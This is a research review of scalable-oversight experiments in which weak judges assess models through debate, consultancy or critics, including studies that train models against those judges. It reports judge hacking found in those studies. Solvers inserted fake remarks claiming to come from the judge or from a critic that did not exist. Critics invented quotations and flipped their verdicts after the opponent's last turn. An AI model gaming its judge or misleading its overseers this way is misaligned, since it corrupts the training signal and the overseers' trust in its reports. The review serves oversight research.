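As judges improved, Khan and colleagues found that debate's lead over consultancy grew, and Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement resolution's lead over debate shrank and then reversed. These results are compatible because debate was the protocol that depended on the judge in both studies.

Model judges mostly deferred to the consultant in consultancy, and judges in disagreement resolution almost always accepted what the experts agreed on. In a debate there is nobody to defer to, so the judge has to decide. Better judges therefore raised accuracy after debate but made little difference to the other two protocols. Consultancy was less accurate than debate in Khan and colleagues' study, so the gap widened as judges improved. In Jiang and colleagues' study, disagreement resolution was more accurate than debate when judges were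 weak, and better judges closed the gap.

This also fits the results for open consultancy on visible tasks. Deferring to the consultant, who was usually right, helped only Kenton and colleagues' weaker judges do better than they did with open debate.

The same reasoning helps to explain the results with human judges. People deferred to consultants less than GPT-4-Turbo did, so replacing the model with people also raised accuracy after consultancy, and debate's lead over consultancy shrank.

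In at least one exception, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the small Qwen2.5-7B judged debates as accurately as GPT-4o. Perhaps comparing two cited claims about masks or vaccines takes less skill than comparing two readings of a story, but nobody has tested that.

Debate improved Gemini Pro 1.5's accuracy on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, but lowered it on tasks where nothing was hidden. This is probably because a stronger judge still needs help when it can't see the text, but needs less help when it can see everything.

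On visible tasks, gains depend on the judge's strength relative to the models that help it. Elasky and colleagues found significant gains in the three most capable of five model pairings, and only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Improving the judge but not the critic would eventually remove the critic's advantage.

The limits on judges' accuracy also differ between the studies. GPT-4-Turbo was still far less accurate after debates than when it could read the story, so model judges had room to improve, while human judges were closer to their limit. In disagreement resolution, when the experts agree, a judge can be more accurate than they are only by overruling them.

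### Comparing the size of the gains

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, changing the protocol raised accuracy more than changing the judge. Replacing debate with disagreement resolution added about 15 points with Gemma as the judge and 10 with GPT-4o-mini. Replacing Gemma with GPT-4o-mini added about 5 points under debate and less than half a point under disagreement resolution.

The protocol's advantage depends heavily on using debate, which did badly here, as the baseline. Compared with double consultancy, disagreement resolution added about 7 points for Gemma and 3 for GPT-4o-mini, while switching to the better judge added about 5. Both changes together raised accuracy from 54.6% to 62.2%, barely more than changing the protocol alone.

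The gain from a better judge depends just as much on the models chosen. Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4o-mini are both small models, and switching to a much stronger judge might have added more. In Khan and colleagues' comparison, where human judges replaced an easily persuaded model, the better judge added about as much as the better protocol.

When Jiang and colleagues ran their experiments, a million input tokens cost $0.15 with GPT-4o-mini and $3 with Claude Sonnet 4, so upgrading the judge was cheap compared with running either exchange between experts. Disagreement resolution can at least stop early, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 often agreed after one turn, whereas every debate ran for five.

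All these gains apply only to questions on which the two experts disagreed. When both experts give the same answer from the start, there is no dispute for debate or disagreement resolution to settle, and only a judge willing to doubt them both can catch a shared mistake.

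## Experiments in which a critic checks a visible answer

When two experts share a mistake, neither has a reason to point it out. Researchers have therefore tried adding a critic to look for errors in a proposed answer. The early studies counted the flaws that critics helped people find and did not measure the accuracy of a final verdict. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, showed model-written critiques to people assessing answers. These people adopted about as many model criticisms as unassisted people found on their own, and edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. They also gave the answers lower ratings.

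In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained LLM critics to review code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic makes a weak model's verdicts more accurate when the weak model can see the full problem and solution. A strong model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires working out a rule from example grids of colored squares and applying it to a new grid. A copy of the same model, the critic, works through the solution and explains why it agrees or disagrees. The two exchange rebuttals, and then the weaker model decides whether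 the solution is right. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle solution counts as correct if it matches the right output grid exactly.

The baseline is open consultancy. Proposers were right between 60% and 74% of the time, so a judge that approved everything would have been right just as often. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers used macro-F1, which averages a score for right solutions and a score for wrong ones.

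The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. The gains in plain accuracy come from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's forum post *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026).

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Open consultancy | With critic and rebuttals | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61.5 | 77.3 | 16 points | 10.9 points |
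| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14 points | 10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14 points | 7.6 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1 point | 1.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 74.1 | 73.9 | 0 points | 0.6 points |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant and those in the bottom two are not, although the experiment could have missed gains of 3 to 5 points in those two rows. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Qwen3.5-35B approved roughly 61% of the wrong programs after open consultancy and 33% after hearing the critic.

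A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might give the critic an unfair advantage, because a judge who is only guessing scores lower if it approves too often. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 50, and one who approves 90% at random scores about 40. Elasky and colleagues replied with the scores that random guessing would have produced at the approval rates observed in the larger Qwen pairing. These were 49.8 with the critic and 48.7 with open consultancy, so the difference in approval rates explains about 1 point of the critic's 14-point lead.

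In June 2026, the researchers added olympiad-style mathematics, and *When does debate help a weak judge* reports gains over open consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. One of the new gains depends on the baseline. On mathematics, gpt-oss-20B scored 68.2 after open consultancy and 74.6 after the full exchange, but it scored 75.0 when it saw only the proposed answer, so the critic merely undid the harm caused by the one-sided argument.

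Elasky and colleagues also dropped a dataset on which their protocol had done badly. In an earlier trial on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges wrongly approved 90% of failing programs after debate and 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers blamed the answer key, and their review found problems in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for the ten dates from January 1 through January 10, but the test accepted only nine, so a judge who approved a correct program would have been marked wrong.

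### Why the critic helped some judges

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of repeating it.

The next table compares each critic's macro-F1 with the judge's, before and after the judge reads a single critique. The critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong verdicts.

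| Judge | Critic's own score | Judge with the solution only | Judge with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74 | 62 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 72 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86 | 66 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 73 | 79 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74 | 73 | 75 |

When the critic was much more accurate than the judge, the judge's accuracy rose to about the critic's. The gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was about as accurate as its judge, so neither could help. In all five pairings, the proposer's model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference does not predict which judges improve.

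To find out whether judges checked the criticism, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of their reasoning and look for work the judges had done themselves, such as tracing a program on an input or deriving a puzzle's rule. In the three pairings that gained accuracy, judges did such work in 78–100% of their correct verdicts under every protocol. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one. Qwen3-4B's share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

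One of the programming problems illustrates a useful check. The task is to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, from a root branch containing all three nodes and two branches containing one each. The proposed program would also accept totals of 3 and 4. Qwen3.5-35B retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic explained the minimum, the judge built its own three-node case, saw the program fail and rejected it.

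With gpt-oss, a critic pointed out that another program gave the wrong result for an input of zero. The program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The judge wrote in a table that the program had a special case for zero and printed 1. The program has no such special case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

This means the protocol can help only if the judge has some ability of its own. A judge that cannot trace a program on the input the critic names can only choose whom to believe. But a judge that is already as good as the critic has nothing to learn from it, so the gain should be largest for judges between these two levels.

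The evidence for the lower end of this range is limited. Three of the five pairings met both requirements and the other two met neither, so they can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check. The problem with gpt-oss-20B also looks more like a habit of deferring than a lack of skill. It scored 79 from the solution alone, the highest of the three judges of programs (though each judged different solutions), and it checked fairly often until a critic was added.

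### The value of a single critique

Nearly all of the critic's benefit came from its opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94–99% of questions. The rebuttals changed more of Qwen3-4B's verdicts but did not improve its macro-F1. They moved 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection.

Leaving out the rebuttals also saves money. Once Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved a puzzle, the cheapest protocol with a critic, which used one critique and a verdict, cost about $0.13. Open consultancy, the baseline that this protocol beat, cost $0.22, and the full exchange cost $0.49.

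In their preliminary test on programs, a second consultant did not help as much as the critic did. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 69.5 to 71.7, which could be due to chance, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 69.4 to 63.8. A second consultant gives the judge more arguments for a solution to read, but no reason to doubt the solution when it is wrong.

Advocacy has some value on the puzzles. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, 21% of its verdicts were rejections of correct answers. Adding the proposer's explanation cut that to 2.5%, apparently by helping the judge see the rule. But wrong approvals rose from 16% of verdicts to 28%, because an explanation can also make a wrong rule look convincing. With the critic and rebuttals, wrong rejections were below 1% of verdicts and wrong approvals were 18.5%.

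### Replacing the judge or its instructions

Elasky and colleagues also gave the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model that had written the solutions and critiques. They then repeated both sets of verdicts with simpler instructions, which no longer told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense, work through an example, demand a specific failing input before rejecting a program, or approve the program if in doubt. Each row of the table covers about 975 problems.

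| Judge and instructions | Solution only | Open consultancy | One critique | With rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

These results are unusually clear evidence that a better protocol and a better judge can substitute for each other. With the original instructions, replacing the smaller judge with the larger one raised macro-F1 by 11.3 points under open consultancy and by 0.4 points under the full exchange. Replacing open consultancy with the full exchange added 14 points for the smaller judge and 3.3 for the larger one, and the 95% confidence intervals for these gains do not overlap. The smaller judge also gained more relative to its room for improvement, since the full exchange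 closed 46% of its distance to a perfect score and 16% of the larger judge's.

The scores with a critic barely changed in any row and stayed close to the critic's own score of 86. This is consistent with the critic's ability setting the limit. If so, raising the limit would take a better critic or a judge able to catch the critic's mistakes.

The instructions mattered almost as much as the judge. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge's gain from the critic and rebuttals fell from 14 points to 7.3 points, because its score under open consultancy rose. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. The larger judge's gain fell to 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

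The original instructions seem to have led the smaller judge to invent errors. In one case, the proposer and the critic were both correct that a program worked. The judge overruled them on the grounds that the program would overwrite the wrong list entry when an index was −1, but the preceding line of code prevents this.

Simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's score by 2 to 7 points under every protocol, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in a format the software could not read.

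The researchers also tried a different small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, on the transcripts from the smaller Qwen pairing, but it got stuck repeating itself so often that they did not report its scores. There is therefore no reported result for the corresponding test with fixed transcripts and a judge too weak to check them.

### How much the judge adds to the critic

As with Jiang and colleagues' experts, the judges who read one critique would have done about as well by always deferring to the critic. They scored 76, 90 and 85 in the three successful pairings, and copying the critic's verdict every time would have scored 74, 90 and 86.

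In the June post, Elasky and colleagues come close to the same conclusion, writing that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's superior ability, with the judge often just approving what the critic says. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right about a program and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop occurs because critics are more often wrong on hard problems.

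This is hard to reconcile with the checking rates of 78–100%. Those rates cover only correct verdicts, and no person has confirmed Claude Opus's assessments of those verdicts. A judge may also write out a check after the critic has already persuaded it, and that check would be counted even though it had not influenced the verdict.

If the critic is better than the judge and trustworthy, a supervisor could leave out the judge. The judge matters when the critic might mislead, but this experiment did not test that case. The experiment's instructions described the exchange as a collaboration in which the proposer and critic could both win. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said the setup was more like a grader with extra steps than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and said they hoped to train models under both cooperative and adversarial rules.

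Another commenter pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same family of models. They may understand each other's arguments unusually well, but they may also miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

### Choosing the most damaging critique

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, also from 2026, tests a critic that is instructed never to concede, even when the solution is right. The study measures how often the solution left at the end of the process is correct, rather than how often the judge is.

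For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read one critique at a time and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The researchers used these estimates to calculate what would happen if the critic drew several critiques and kept the one that lowered the judge's estimate most, while the proposer drew several solutions and kept the one whose estimate stayed highest under critique. Drawing one critique represents an ordinary critic, and drawing ten represents a critic optimized to win.

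The 28 questions covered programming, puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 set and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered the chance of picking a correct one, because it favored programs that exploited the judge's errors. An ordinary critic prevented this, and optimizing the critic made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks.

One programming problem includes a case in which a walker starts in the middle of three points in a row and moves to a random neighboring point at each step. The program must calculate the average number of steps needed to visit both ends. The right answer is 5: one step to reach an end, then four on average to reach the other. The proposed formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic also got 6 and found no fault, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a more damaging critique,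 the critic wrongly gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The paper presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The case does break the program, but the critic's own answer is also wrong. The judge reached the right verdict without catching this error, which is unsurprising because it had to answer in one word without reasoning first. When a critic was present, letting the judge reason first made little difference to the overall results.

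Rebuttals helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on Lean proofs. They may have been more useful than in Elasky and colleagues' experiment because the critic could not concede, so it also attacked correct solutions, and the proposer could then answer its false objections. On Lean, letting the proposer think more worked better than adding a critic.

In a follow-up comment on the Arcadia study, a researcher reported that averaging the judge's estimates over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. A supervisor who can get ten critiques may therefore do better to average the judge's estimates over all of them than to look for the harshest.

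Arcadia Alignment used too few questions to rule out a small benefit from optimizing the critic. Picking the best of ten is also a much weaker form of optimization than reinforcement learning, which Kenton and colleagues used in 2026 to train critics along with the models they criticized.

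## Experiments that train models against a weak judge

Most of the experiments so far tested judges on transcripts from models that had not been trained against them. A judge's accuracy may fall once a model is trained on its verdicts, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors.

Suppose a judge correctly assesses 95% of a model's solutions, but approves any solution that ends with a claim that it was double-checked. If one solution in a hundred ends that way, the flaw barely affects the judge's accuracy. But training rewards that ending, so soon nearly every solution has it, and the judge approves them all, including the wrong ones.

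Judges can also miss ordinary mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school word problems with larger models as judges. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers poorly predicts how accurate it will remain when a model is trained against it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that judges with similar accuracy before training differed once training began, and that the more capable ones lost less accuracy.

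### A solver with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could keep a judge accurate during training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they kept fixed. Flash Lite solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

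In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique before voting, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. One model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. For comparison, the researchers trained a solver that was rewarded for matching the true answers.

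They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, TN the number of incorrect ones it rejects, FP the number of incorrect ones it approves, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

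The coefficient can show a decline that accuracy partly hides. Suppose a judge reads 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones. It approves 63 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 81% and an MCC of 0.53. After some training, it approves 69 right ones and 27 wrong ones. Its accuracy is still 72%, because most solutions are right, but its MCC has dropped to 0.20.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the solver's own accuracy fell. The solver had learned to write remarks as if they came from the judge or an imaginary critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

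In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile, one at a time, and a secretary types them from the top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always came next and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may type several others before the boss delivers it, so the correct answer is 704. The judge approved the solution, which included a comment that the critic could find no flaws, although this version of the training had no critic.

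With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, but this seldom won a majority of the votes. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came entirely from votes against the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded.

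### Peak accuracy and stability

The table gives the highest accuracy the solver reached on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap to training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

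The researchers consider stability more important than the 2-point gain. The baseline reaches 72.6% only if someone stops training at the right moment, which the researchers could find because they had an answer key. A supervisor without an answer key would see only the reward, which keeps rising as accuracy falls. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, so the stopping point mattered much less. Comparing peak accuracies therefore understates how much a critic would help such a supervisor. Training did take longer with a critic, partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the solver's role.

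Other changes to the protocol did not work. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward. Lechner and colleagues show that adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge, but none of the alternatives tried here beat it.

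In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic gave nearly all the benefit of an optimized one. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimizing the critic may matter only once the solver has begun to exploit an ordinary critic, which may not happen with best-of-N selection.

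### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a weaker judge to test whether it would rely more on the debate. They used Flash Lite again but turned off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They also added a version in which the solver could reply to the critique before the judge voted.

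The results appear only as plots, so the table describes them in words.

| | No critic | Critic | Critic and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard judge | The solver exploited the judge, and accuracy fell after its peak | The judge's MCC was stable for much longer | No better than a critic alone |
| Weakened judge | The solver exploited the judge sooner | The judge's MCC was much less stable than the standard judge's | The solver was nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and a critic |

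Each extra turn made the weakened judge's MCC more stable and the solver more accurate. In preliminary experiments, the reply brought no benefit with the standard judge, apparently because a critic was already enough to keep that judge reliable. The extra round and the stronger judge were therefore substitutes in this experiment.

The weakened judge with a reply started with a lower MCC than the standard judge with a critic, but both scores fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may affect the solver's final accuracy more than the starting level does. If they are right, a test on fixed transcripts misses the more important factor, because it measures only the starting level.

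The reply probably helped because the weakened judge was easy to fool. When the critic had the last word, it often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge tended to believe it. A reply let the solver correct these false claims.

In one example, y = 3x/4 and x^y = y^x. The solver correctly found x = 256/81 and y = 64/27. The critic named no error but told the judge to check the calculus closely. The solver replied that its derivative was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge approved the solution in four sentences. Other replies were less helpful, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge still seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when the solver replied.

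Arcadia Alignment found a similar pattern on ten programming problems. Letting the judge reason first improved the chosen solutions when there was no critic but made little difference when there was one. In both studies, the debaters' arguments seem to have partly substituted for the judge's own reasoning.

This is the most direct evidence from training that a better protocol can partly substitute for a stronger judge, but it covers only one kind of weakness. The weakened judge was the same model with the same knowledge of mathematics, so it could probably follow an argument that it had no room to work out itself. A less capable model might not be able to, and debates made the small Gemma judges less accurate in two earlier experiments.

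The size and reliability of the effect are also uncertain. Kenton and colleagues give the number of runs for their main comparison but not for the weakened judge, and without printed figures it is hard to say how close "nearly as accurate" is. They also did not compare how much compute each approach uses. The reply requires the larger model to reason and write again, while restoring the judge's strength only requires the smaller model to think before answering. When a better judge is available, using it may well take less compute. The extra round would be more valuable when no better judge exists, as would be the case for people overseeing a system more capable than they are.

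### Word limits on the critic

These results depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the study that the solver's accuracy then collapsed, because a right answer gets hardly more reward than a wrong one when the judge rejects nearly everything.

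The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words for critiques and replies, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the solver's original solution or either side's private reasoning. Peak accuracy was similar with all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable.

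A critic limited to 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle error, so the judge may approve a solution that a longer critique would have shown to be wrong. Kenton and colleagues regard the limit as a stopgap. They think training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players.

The critic also has the advantage of speaking second. Kenton and colleagues accept some of this imbalance, and even some lying by the critic, because after training they would keep only the solver's first answer. A false critique would then do harm only if it distorts the solver's reward during training.

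The limit was necessary because length could sway this judge. The researchers suggest that a strong enough judge might allow longer exchanges without being exploited. If so, a better judge would make a richer protocol possible, and improvements to judges and protocols would be complements.

### Rising accuracy despite a misled judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge, but their critic did learn to exploit the judge. The solver and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions during training. The solver's accuracy still rose, ending above that of a solver trained without a critic and below that of one trained on true answers.

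The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it called the solution correct in the first and wrong in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply.

The solver was able to improve while its judge got worse because, as Arcadia Alignment points out, the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose the judge approves 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are right, its MCC is only about 0.1, yet the solver's average reward is still twice as high for a right answer. In one test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed both the solver and the critic to mislead it. The judge did worse than usual, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same, because the solver soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

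The judge may have fared worse in Wells and colleagues' experiment for several reasons. Kenton and colleagues point to the easier problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them and judge most of the solutions correctly, so it had little left to learn in either task. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens.

Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, never gained from honesty and always spoke last. But the same rules applied in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, so they cannot fully explain the difference. The length of the critiques might explain it, since a turn of 768 tokens allows several hundred words, well above the 150-word limit on Kenton and colleagues' critic. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

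Wells and colleagues reported only one run of each protocol and put more work into the debate instructions than the baseline instructions. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of a gain in accuracy than Kenton and colleagues' repeated runs.

### Training against a stronger judge

Kenton and colleagues never trained against a judge stronger than Flash Lite. Wells and colleagues trained against a stronger one, a copy of the debaters' own model. With that judge, all the protocols finished at about the same accuracy, and the critic took longer to exploit the judge. We would expect this if a better judge left the critic with less to add. But the stronger judge was almost always right at the start of training, so no protocol had much room to improve accuracy.

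Wang tests training without a critic and gives clearer evidence of the judge's effect. The table shows the accuracy of two small Qwen models on 200 held-out word problems, before and after 150 steps of training with Qwen judges of three sizes.

| Model in training | Before training | 1.5-billion judge | 3-billion judge | 7-billion judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 33% | 9% | 25% | 33% |
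| 1.5 billion parameters | 61% | 43% | 59% | 61% |

Replacing the smallest judge with the largest raised final accuracy by 24 points for one model and 18 for the other, but only by preventing a loss. On average across runs, accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level under any judge, while training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points. A stronger judge therefore had much the same effect as a critic in Kenton and colleagues' study, where most of the benefit also came from avoiding a decline.

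The gains from a better judge cannot be compared directly with the gains from a critic, because the two studies used very different models and problems. Nearly all of Wang's judges were also at least as large as the model in training, and they answered yes or no without reasoning. A judge's size did not reliably predict how much more often it would approve wrong answers as training went on. With the smaller model in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 37% of the gap between its starting value and 100%. The rise was 67% of the gap for a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and 85% for an OLMo judge with 7 billion.

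Letting the judge reason is another way to strengthen it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers tasks whose answers software cannot check. Models trained with ordinary judges earned rising rewards from those judges, but their scores from a separate "gold-standard" judge fell. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold-standard judge, but according to Wang's summary they did so partly by producing adversarial outputs. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from fooling the second judge as well.

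Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training will exploit any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something such as a critic prevents it. But a critic can help only so much if the judge is hard to persuade. In a further test, they used true answers to reward a critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing Flash Lite of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too inconsistent. A stronger judge might make better use of the same critic. To test this, researchers could train the same solver against Flash Lite and against a stronger judge, each with and without a critic, on problems hard enough that neither judge starts near its limit.
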